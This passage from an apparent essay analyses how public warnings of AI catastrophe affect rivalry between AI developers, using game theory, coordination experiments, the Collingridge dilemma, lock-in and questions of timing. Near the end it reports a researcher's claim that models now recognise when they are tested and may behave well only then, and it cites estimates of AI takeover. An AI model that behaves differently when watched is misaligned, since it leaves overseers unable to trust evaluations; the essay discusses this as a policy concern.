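| It holds back and its rival races | −2 | −6 | −10 |

If the risk is 10%, each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (3 rather than −2). Both therefore race and get 3 each, although both would get 6 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 30%, each does better by matching its rival, whether that means holding back (6 rather than 4) or racing (−1 rather than −6). This is an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a risk of 20%.

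A warning that raises both developers' estimates from 10% to 30% therefore gives them a reason to hold back that they didn't have before. They still need to trust each other. Let q be the probability, in one developer's opinion, that the other will hold back. Holding back gives 6q − 20d(1 − q) on average, and racing gives 10q + 5(1 − q) − 20d. Holding back pays when

q > 5 / (1 + 20d).

At a 30% risk of catastrophe, a developer needs to be at least 71% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. This is because holding back loses it 5 if the rival races and gains it only 2 if the rival also holds back. At a 50% risk, the gain rises to 6 and the required confidence falls to 45%. Shared alarm about the danger therefore makes it easier for the developers to cooperate.

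Now suppose both developers put the risk at 30% and each is 75% sure the other will hold back, so both do. Then a widely read warning convinces them that the risk is 50%, and the same publicity describes AI companies as reckless, which cuts their trust from 75% to 40%. The higher risk lowers the trust needed for holding back to 45%, but their trust is now below that, so both race. By their new estimate of the risk, each gets a payoff of −5 instead of 6. If their trust had fallen only to 50%, they would still be holding back.

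### What the result depends on

This game makes assumptions that are not quite true of AI companies. The developers choose only once, so neither can punish the other later for racing. They agree about the risk and the payoffs, care only about their average score, and face no danger if both hold back.

Two other assumptions affect the result even more. The first is that the winner gets the prize even if a catastrophe follows. That may be reasonable for a disaster the winner survives, but not for extinction. If a catastrophe also destroyed the prize, the trust needed to hold back would be 41% at a risk of 30% and 19% at a risk of 50%. At the higher risk, the two developers in the example would keep holding back, because their trust is 40%.

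The game also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, so a developer that expects its rival to race can decide that it might as well race too. But two companies in a close race may take less care than one with a clear lead. If the second racer raised the risk of catastrophe by more than 25 percentage points, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to race. The added expected loss would exceed 5 points (25% of 20), which is all that a second racer can expect to win. Yudkowsky's prediction that Facebook's researchers would destroy the world a year after DeepMind and Anthropic backed off implies that an extra racer adds very little risk. Someone who thinks that a single careful leader would have a good chance of avoiding disaster should expect a second racer to add a lot.

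The d in the formula is a conditional forecast, the risk if somebody races, so an unconditional p(doom) is a poor substitute for it. Of the two forecasters described earlier who both published 16%, one feared unrestrained development but hoped for restraint. In this game, a developer that shared her views would hold back, while one that shared her colleague's would race. A company that sees only the 16% can't tell which forecaster its rival agrees with.

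### Why private fear isn't enough

A developer's trust in its rival depends partly on what it thinks the rival believes. Suppose two developers each privately put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and at that level each would cooperate if it expected the other to. But each thinks the other puts the risk at 10%, and a developer who believed that would race whatever its rival did. Each therefore expects the other to race, and races too.

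A private message doesn't necessarily help. If a mutual friend tells Anna, who runs one company, that her rival Ben is worried too, she no longer thinks he is an optimist, but she knows he may still think she is one. He would then expect her to race and would race himself, so she should race as well. If the friend also tells Ben about Anna, each may still wonder what the other has been told. People stop reasoning like this after a few steps, but one or two can be enough to destroy trust. A public announcement that both hear in the same room removes all these doubts at once, so common knowledge of a danger can matter more than how strongly each person privately believes in it.

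Common knowledge of the danger makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two developers may both know that the risk is 50%, and each may know that the other knows, yet they may still expect each other to race. They would be right, because each would race for fear that the other will. To cooperate, each also needs a reason to expect the other to hold back.

### Fire alarms

Yudkowsky wrote about a similar problem in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. They didn't want to look foolish, and took other people's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

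Yudkowsky argued that smoke is usually better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm is useful because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will laugh at them for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. However impressive the systems became, respectable people would keep saying that AGI was far away, and others would keep waiting for a signal.

Katja Grace disagreed in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She called the embarrassment of looking frightened "fear shame" and thought that something much weaker than a fire alarm could reduce it. In her view, people who want others to take AI seriously don't have to wait for one decisive event. Public concern about climate change, for example, grew over decades without an event that settled the argument.

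The events of September 2026 fit Grace's account better. The heads of rival companies called for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation, although no AI system had proved beyond dispute that humanity was in danger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter in which AI company employees asked for ways to slow development, had already made it less embarrassing to speak up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

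A student who leaves a burning building is safe even if everyone else stays, but the staff of a company that leaves the AI race can still die in a catastrophe caused by a company that continues. A fire alarm can therefore get people to leave just by reducing their embarrassment and their doubt about the danger. Anyone who wants AI companies to stop also has to address each company's doubt that the others will stop.

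### When people follow a public number too closely

People who want to act in step with others have a reason to rely on information the others also have. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled the consequences in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person wants to choose a number close to both the truth and the numbers other people choose. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the truth, and each person also has a private estimate.

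Suppose a developer's own tests suggest a 40% risk of catastrophe while the published figure is 10%, and the two estimates are equally reliable. The best guess is halfway, at 25%. But if three-quarters of the developer's reward depends on matching other developers, it will give the public figure a weight of 80% and act as if the risk were 16%. Other developers do the same, so an error in the public figure shifts all their decisions in the same direction, whereas errors in their private estimates tend to cancel out.

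Morris and Shin showed that a more reliable public estimate can make people worse off on average, because they stop using what they know privately. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this requires unusual conditions. The public estimate must have less than an eighth of the precision of the private ones, and people must care more about matching each other than about the truth. Public p(doom) figures might be very imprecise, but it is less clear that the companies' private estimates are more than eight times as precise.

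The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other. With AI, society might gain a great deal if all developers slowed down together. In a 2004 paper, George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan studied economies in which coordination is valuable. They found that when people's choices depend strongly on one another, better public information helps people coordinate on either a good outcome or a bad one. A famous p(doom) could likewise help developers agree to stop or convince them all that a race is under way.

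### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found another way information can do harm. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe).

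Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If both know both skill levels, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.2 it chooses 0.2, because if it were any more careful, the other team could drop all precautions and overtake it. The risk is therefore highest when the teams learn that they are almost level. Two random skills between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average safety level is also a third and the average risk rises to 67%.

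The leader's choice of safety level also depends on enmity, which is how bad each team considers a rival's victory. If both teams considered it only half as bad, the leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 0.4. Publicity that makes a rival's victory seem worse would therefore make the race more dangerous, even if it didn't change anyone's opinion of the technology.

The information in the model concerns how capable the teams are, and the teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, so this isn't an argument against publishing p(doom). Forecasts of when AI will arrive don't show who is ahead either. According to Portfolio, AI researchers' estimate of when machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 one. A company may hurry when it reads this, but it can't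 learn from the date whether a rival is close behind, as it can from published test scores.

The model also suggests how outsiders should check an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they can monitor safety practices. Evaluators build trust if they tell rivals that a company is keeping its promises, but if they also reveal exactly how good its unreleased models are, they could start the kind of close race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. They could avoid this by reporting only whether the company is staying within the agreed limits.

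### Experiments with a shared loss

Economists and biologists have tested whether people cooperate when their whole group will suffer if they don't. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran one of the best-known experiments, which simulated dangerous climate change. They put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it collected less, the students lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

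| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | What each student expects to keep if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A student who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. At a 10% risk, reaching the target would have left the groups poorer on average, so they were right not to. At 50%, the students would have done equally well either way. Cooperating was clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and even there half of the groups failed, though narrowly. With only ten groups at each risk level, the difference between five successes at 90% and one at 50% could be chance, but the difference between five and none at 10% probably isn't.

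These results support warning people who underestimate a serious danger. They also show that an accurate warning isn't always enough, since every student in the 90% groups knew the exact risk. A higher risk had even less effect in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, perhaps because its players could gain by beating an opponent, unlike Milinski's students, who shared the loss.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had people play a game in which a group had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. Players could suggest a group target and pledge an amount before paying. When they knew exactly how much was needed, they usually contributed enough. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity made little difference, but when players didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed.

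Suppose ten players will each lose €30 if the group pays too little. If the target is known to be €150 and the others have paid €135, the last player can save her €30 by paying €15. But if the target is equally likely to be anywhere from €100 to €200, each extra euro she pays lowers the risk of loss by one percentage point, which is worth 30 cents to her and €3 to the group. She would therefore rather pay nothing and have the others pay more, as would every other player. A known target creates an assurance game, but uncertainty about the target turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

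AI developers face this kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows how much they would have to slow down or how much testing they would have to do to avoid a catastrophe. Warnings that emphasise how terrible extinction would be may therefore add little, since the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated whether or not they knew the size of the loss. Research that shows which systems are dangerous could help more. Governments could also agree on a clear limit, such as a maximum amount of computing for one training run, without being sure that it was the right one. The limit would help only if developers had a reason to keep to it, for example because their rivals would notice a breach and stop holding back too. The players in the experiment could also agree on a target, but they still contributed too little when the real threshold was uncertain.

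Other features of the experiments don't carry over to AI development. The students could believe the stated risk because the researchers controlled it, while AI developers disagree about the danger. Milinski's students also saw after each round what everyone had paid, but a company can train a model in secret. And a generous student could pay extra to make up for a stingy one, whereas careful developers can't make up for another developer if it builds an AI system that kills everyone.

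### The July letter as a signal of willingness

To trust each other, AI companies would need some sign that their rivals are willing to slow down. The July 2026 letter looks like one, because its signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

Because the signatures are public, each company knows that senior people at its rivals are worried, and that those rivals know its own senior people are worried too. This helps solve Anna and Ben's problem. But the letter also contains pessimism about cooperation, describing every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, adds that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's staff would welcome an agreement and that OpenAI will keep going until there is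 one.

The signatories didn't promise to slow down if others did. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, points out that they neither call for a pause nor propose to slow today's models. They want governments to prepare the means to slow progress in case AI begins to improve itself too quickly. Most of them also can't decide what their employers do.

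An explicit promise might not have added much. The game theorist Robert Aumann observed in 1990 that a player's assurance is worthless if he would want to give it whatever he planned to do. In the game above, a developer would say "We'll stop if you do" whether it planned to hold back or to race. Either way it wants its rival to hold back, and if it plans to race, that is because it can then win the whole prize.

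For the same reason, a developer that wants a binding agreement hasn't shown that it would hold back without one. Even at a risk of 10%, where racing is always the better choice for each developer, both would prefer a treaty that gives them 6 each to a race that gives them 3 each. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suspects the companies of wanting the state to protect them from competition. He argues that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval.

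AI developers can slow down alone, as Sacks says, but those that keep going may still be afraid. In an assurance game, a frightened developer that doesn't trust its rival will race. American companies also have a legal reason to want the government involved. Amodei thinks they need a waiver from competition law, because the authorities could otherwise treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for such a waiver before it addresses safety, according to the Los Angeles Times.

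### Signals that cost something

A company can make its willingness to coordinate more believable by doing something it wouldn't do if it planned to race. For example, it can let outside evaluators watch its work, as Anthropic committed to do before any rival had agreed to. It can also pause its work for a while, which means giving up more.

In November, Geoffrey Irving made the case for trying a unilateral pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a reply to Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who had argued against pausing alone. Irving proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped research on making AI more capable. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would start training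 again if its rivals didn't follow.

The two-developer game shows why a reversible pause is attractive. At a risk of 50%, two developers that race get −5 each. Suppose one of them pauses, and resumes after a few weeks if its rival hasn't joined it. A failed pause loses it 1 point, leaving it with −6, but it gets 6 if its rival joins for good. The pause is worth trying if it has more than about an 8% chance of success. A developer that had to hold back permanently would want to be at least 45% sure that its rival would do the same.

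This assumes that the company can catch up again after a short pause and can tell whether its rival has really stopped. A company that promises "we'll pause if you pause" also has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which Irving thinks companies tend not to do. Someone who wants a pause may therefore do better to ask one company to stop first, even if the conditional promise seems easier to get. SMARTmania reports that Irving also thinks the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could simply stop.

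The delay Anthropic announced at the end of November resembles Irving's proposal but is less ambitious. If rivals lengthen their own schedules in the following months, that would be evidence that a company can start a slowdown by going first.

Companies could also slow down a little instead of stopping. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. If a developer that slowed down partially lost 2 points instead of 5 when its rival kept racing, and still got the full benefit when both slowed down, the bar at a risk of 30% would fall from 71% to 50%. But if a small slowdown brought only a small benefit, the bar might not fall at all.

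### What researchers want and what they expect of one another

Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) takes the survey as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

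The survey is so small that even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random, the 55% who wanted a slowdown or a suspension could easily be 45% or 65% in the whole field. It is also hard to compare with earlier surveys. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, while respondents to the December 2024 AI Impacts survey were evenly split between a faster and a slower pace. The three surveys asked different questions, so the higher figure in October doesn't prove that researchers changed their minds after Coxon's resignation.

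Researchers also want a slower pace for different reasons. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the researchers Cybernews surveyed put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. But only 20.4% chose AI systems with the wrong goals as the main risk of the next ten years, while 37.9% chose misuse by people. Someone who mainly fears misuse may want to slow down a hostile country but not her own, so a warning could make her keener to race.

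The survey doesn't show whether the researchers themselves would hold back if their main rivals did. Someone would have to ask them, or better still their employers, and also ask how likely they think those rivals are to say yes. Those estimates could be wrong, and publishing the answers could correct them. In a 2024 study of climate change, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but that people on average thought only 43% of their compatriots were. If AI developers underestimate one another in the same way, publishing their answers would raise their trust in one another without changing anyone's p(doom). Publication would lower that trust if developers turned out to be less willing than their rivals had hoped.

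Public appeals can fail if the audience distrusts the people making them. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, considers this the main barrier to a quick pause, because few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from it. The problem is worse between countries. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China was calling the American companies' appeal a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese developer that believes this will see an American offer to slow down as an attempt to stay ahead, and will trust American companies less than if they had said nothing. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned in his comment on the July letter that pacing development "works only if it is done internationally".

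### The conditions that decide it

Publicity about the danger is more likely to help developers hold back when:

- they had thought the risk so low that racing seemed worthwhile whatever their rivals did;
- they hear the warning together, so that each knows the others have heard it;
- they expect a catastrophe to destroy the winner's prize, or an extra racer to add a lot to the danger;
- they can see rivals doing something costly, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a model;
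- they have a clear limit to keep to and can tell when someone breaks it;
- they can try a short or partial slowdown and reverse it if nobody follows.

It is more likely to block cooperation when:

- it reduces their trust in rivals by more than it lowers the trust they need;
- it portrays the race as unstoppable, or a rival's victory as no better than extinction;
- it reveals that the leading developers are almost level;
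- it gives a single p(doom) that is low only because the forecaster expected restraint;
- it leaves them guessing how much restraint would be enough;
- the other side takes the call for restraint as a trick.

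## Whether it is easier to steer early than late

Developers and governments that are willing to restrain AI still have to decide when to do it. If they act on an early warning, they have more options but little evidence about which is best. They will probably understand the danger better if they wait, but some of the options may be gone by then. The effect of a forecast therefore depends partly on when people hear it and on whether it includes an estimate of how much time they have, which many p(doom) figures lack.

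### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018).

Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The pollution is now well known, but so much else depends on cars that change is slow and costly.

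Unlike with the car, some people claim to know the worst outcome of AI in advance. But they don't know how it would come about, so a high p(doom) solves at most half the problem.

The record of controlling technology since 1980 is better than Collingridge's dilemma might suggest. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that countries successfully regulated pollution from cars, though they started only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. He also counts nuclear power as a success, although Collingridge saw it as the clearest case of the dilemma. Nobody could reliably calculate the risk of a meltdown, but operators built several layers of protection into the equipment, procedures and training.

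Parson adds that late rules are good enough only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible before the rules catch up. The history of the car can therefore reassure people who expect AI to cause gradual, repairable harm, but not those who expect a sudden loss of control.

### How a course becomes locked in

Economists use the term lock-in when past choices have made changing course very costly or impossible. Puffert gives the example of railway tracks in *Path Dependence*. The English engineer George Stephenson set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred wider tracks, but new lines had to connect with old ones, and over half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width.

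*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models what happens when technologies improve as more people adopt them. In a version that Puffert reproduces, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10, and technology B gives its first user 4. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten users it gains, and B's rises by 3. After 90 users, B's payoff would be 31 and A's would be 19. But each newcomer picks the technology with the higher current payoff, which is A, so nobody adopts B.

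A government could pay people to choose B until it no longer needed help. If payoffs rise evenly from one user to the next, the bill depends heavily on when the government starts:

| Users who have already chosen A | Subsidy the next user needs to choose B | Total subsidy until B needs no more help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 63 |
| 50 | 11 | 207 |
| 90 | 15 | 383 |

A government that waits until 90 people have chosen A pays six times as much as one that acts earlier, and a small subsidy is no longer enough. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an island where drivers can use either side of the road. Once everyone drives on the left, a small reward for driving on the right won't persuade anyone to switch.

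In AI, technology B might be a way of building systems that are easier to understand and control but perform worse at first. Every model that companies train with present methods gives engineers more experience with those methods, and B falls further behind. Arthur also found that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A forecast that present methods will soon lead to superintelligence could therefore draw money and researchers to those methods, even if the forecaster meant it as a warning.

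The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people aren't so short-sighted. If B will be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. They doubted that an inferior technology would survive for long if replacing it were worth the cost. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor, especially about new products. The owner of a safer AI would also have trouble making the money back, because most of the people the AI would protect aren't customers and can't be charged for the protection. A government could pay on their behalf, but it would have to know which technology was B.

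A technology also gains defenders as it spreads. Parson describes how companies and users who benefit from a product resist rules against it, often successfully in the first round or two. Some AI users may already find it hard to work without it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If those companies had to switch off a dangerous model, they might lose much of their ability to write software.

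Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. If a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement and the danger is four years away, legislators have one year to start. The bills Congress discussed after the September warnings suggest that even frightened legislators may not start in time.

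### What to do early and what to leave for later

All this favours acting early, but people who act early may work on the wrong thing. The philosopher Toby Ord weighed both sides in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called the main argument for waiting "nearsightedness", because people see distant dangers less clearly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

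Ord thought, however, that work that builds up resources or corrects a general direction is better done early. An hour spent recruiting people early could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Money, political influence and trained staff also remain useful if the danger differs from what people expected. Ord estimated that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early.

Some research may also need an early start because its steps have to happen in order. If researchers need to solve five hard problems one after another to make superintelligence safe, a government can't make up for a late start just by hiring five times as many people. Ord was less certain of this argument than of the others, since the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

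A commenter on the essay said that people who want to build a movement need interesting research for others to join, and that they learn things from doing research that they wouldn't learn from planning. Ord had partly allowed for this, accepting that some early research was worth doing to find out whether the danger was real, or to make the field respectable enough to attract other scientists.

If Ord is right, an early forecast of catastrophe does the most good when it leads people to create something flexible. Britain's AI Security Institute can test whatever models companies build next, so it would still be useful if companies stopped using today's methods, while a law written for one kind of model might not be.

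### Comparing an early measure with a late one

Suppose a government can adopt a safety measure now at a cost of 1, with a 30% chance that it is the right one. Or it can wait until it understands the danger better. The later measure has an 80% chance of being right but only a 70% chance of coming in time, so it succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

Acting early gets the government 0.30 successes per unit of cost. If lock-in has raised the cost of the late measure to 4, acting late gets it only 0.14. If the late measure costs only 1.5, acting late gets it 0.37, so it should wait. The two are equally good value when the late measure costs about 1.9.

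Value for money is the right test if the government could spend what it saves on reducing other dangers just as well. With extinction, it may care more about the overall chance of success, which is higher for the late measure whatever it costs. The government can also do both, by acting now and trying again later if the first measure turns out to be wrong. Assume that it finds out in time, and that the first failure doesn't affect the second attempt:

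| Plan | Chance of success | Average cost if the late measure costs 4 | Average cost if it costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early measure only | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Late measure only | 56% | 4 | 1.5 |
| Early measure, then the late one if needed | 69% | 3.8 | 2.05 |
| The same, but a wrong early measure causes delay | 50% | 3.8 | 2.05 |

When the late measure is expensive, doing both costs less on average than waiting and is more likely to work, because the government has a 30% chance of never needing the late measure. In the last row, a mistaken early law creates an agency and an industry that defend it, which halves the chance that the correction comes in time and leaves the government worse off than if it had waited.

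Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He also advised keeping several technical options open, which is easier in a system of many small units than in one that relies on a few enormous ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite his dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work.

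Croy objects that easily corrected decisions tend to be expensive, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on correcting a harm without foreseeing it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. He concludes that people need at least a rough prediction of how serious mistakes could be. A p(doom) might provide one. If it is reliable enough to show that a mistake could be catastrophic, it can justify paying for rules that are easy to change, even when nobody knows which rules are right.

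Parson similarly recommends that authorities set controls on AI and other fast-moving technologies early, then tighten or loosen them as they learn. He would give technical experts more power to make these changes, and admits this raises questions about democratic accountability. Biologists tried a version of this approach in the 1970s, when they paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The disaster some had feared didn't happen, though Parson notes that this could have been luck.

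The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. They were a small, close-knit group, and public agencies could influence them through research funding. AI companies pay for their own research and compete with one another.

### How much time is left

Amodei and Coxon both think there is little time left. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Fortune describes his earlier predictions as largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities but less reliable about its effects. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace that would give people "an extra year or two".

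Coxon gave an even closer deadline, telling the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The article describes this as a point of no return within roughly a year, although the end of 2027 was nearly 16 months away. In his resignation thread, Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

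The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters because preventing a catastrophe can require acting well before it happens. If Coxon is right about both dates, a government that acts in 2029 will be too late, even though everyone is still alive. Someone who hears only "10% within a decade" learns roughly when the catastrophe might happen, but not how early governments would have to act to prevent it.

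In the example above, if the late measure costs 1.5, waiting is better value only when the measure has more than a 56% chance of coming in time. Someone who believes Coxon will put that chance well below 56% and act now, while someone who expects slow progress might put it at 95% and wait, even if both have the same p(doom).

Ord's advice depends on the date too. In 2014 he cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, so he thought most of the risk was decades away and that recruiting was more urgent than specific research. If Amodei is right, the later period has arrived and researchers should work on the specific problem. If human-level AI is more likely to arrive around 2042, the date from the latest AI Impacts survey, it still makes sense to put a lot of effort into training people and building institutions.

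The value of an extra year or two depends on how people use it. One critic of Anthropic put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20% even if the company were three months ahead of its rivals and used the lead to be careful. The critic thought the risk would be substantially lower if the lead were two or three years and the company used it well for safety work. Companies that can manage only one long pause would also want to time it well. If they pause too early, their researchers will have only weaker systems to study, and if they wait too long, they may already have lost control.

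However, waiting may not bring better knowledge. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon says that more capable models are becoming harder to monitor and that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. If AI systems behave well only when they notice a test, researchers could have more evidence in 2028 than they do today but less reason to trust it.

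Agreement may, however, become easier with time. According to Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026), Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable, but he was less hopeful about preventing a global race. A government could wait for a more alarming incident to win over its opponents, but it would be betting that the incident comes early enough to help and does only limited damage.

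People who expect slower progress, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, worry more about bad rules. Parson explains why they might be right. "Artificial intelligence" covers many different technologies, so a law aimed at the whole category can restrict harmless products and miss dangerous ones. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning, and the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the break-in that prompted it. These problems are reasons to write the rules carefully and make them easy to amend, but they justify a long wait only if the critics are also right that there is plenty of time.

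### The cost of crying wolf

A warning with a date is more useful than one without, but the date may pass uneventfully. In mid-2025 one LessWrong user suggested that if the world still felt much the same in 2028, people worried about AI should pause and reconsider their focus on doom. The user thought the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. That makes sense when the danger is immediate, but when it develops slowly, people who stay frightened for years will end up exhausted and still in danger.

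Several people replied that 2028 was too early for such a test. One said most people they knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 most likely. Another expected the growth of computing power to slow substantially around 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then, which would make the early 2030s a better time for the test. One of *AI 2027*'s authors said he had honestly believed its timing and had since moved his estimate back by about a year.

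The more confident a forecast was, the more an uneventful year should count against it. Suppose a listener thinks a pessimist and a sceptic are equally likely to understand AI. The pessimist gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and the sceptic gives it almost none. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the listener's confidence in the pessimist should fall only from 50% to 44%. If the pessimist had said 80%, it should fall to 17%.

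Listeners don't necessarily make this distinction. If humanity is alive in 2036, that will be the outcome Hubinger considered far more likely, but many people will remember him as the man who said AI would kill everyone. One participant in the LessWrong discussion admitted that the earliest dates get too much attention. They are worth discussing because a danger that may come soon is the one that needs action now. But the public may conclude that experts confidently predicted the earliest date, and blame them when it passes.

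Early dates can also distort what people fund. Another participant pointed out that even if everyone is right that the next ten years matter most, a project that would pay off in 30 years gets nothing if each funder supports only the projects at the top of the list.

The LessWrong user who proposed the 2028 test predicted that if nothing terrible happened, people would credit the warnings for it. The user wanted them to decide in advance how they would tell a warning that had worked from one that had been wrong. For example, someone who thinks a pause prevented a disaster should be able to name the companies that paused and the systems they didn't build.

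Weather studies conflict on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of more than 4,000 people in the American South-east, found that the local rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. Death counts are more convincing than people's accounts of their own behaviour, though areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

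LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested a possible remedy in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

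This somewhat supports publishing "10% within a decade" instead of "AI will kill us by 2036". But the participants could compare the probabilities with what happened on many nights, which nobody can do with a p(doom).
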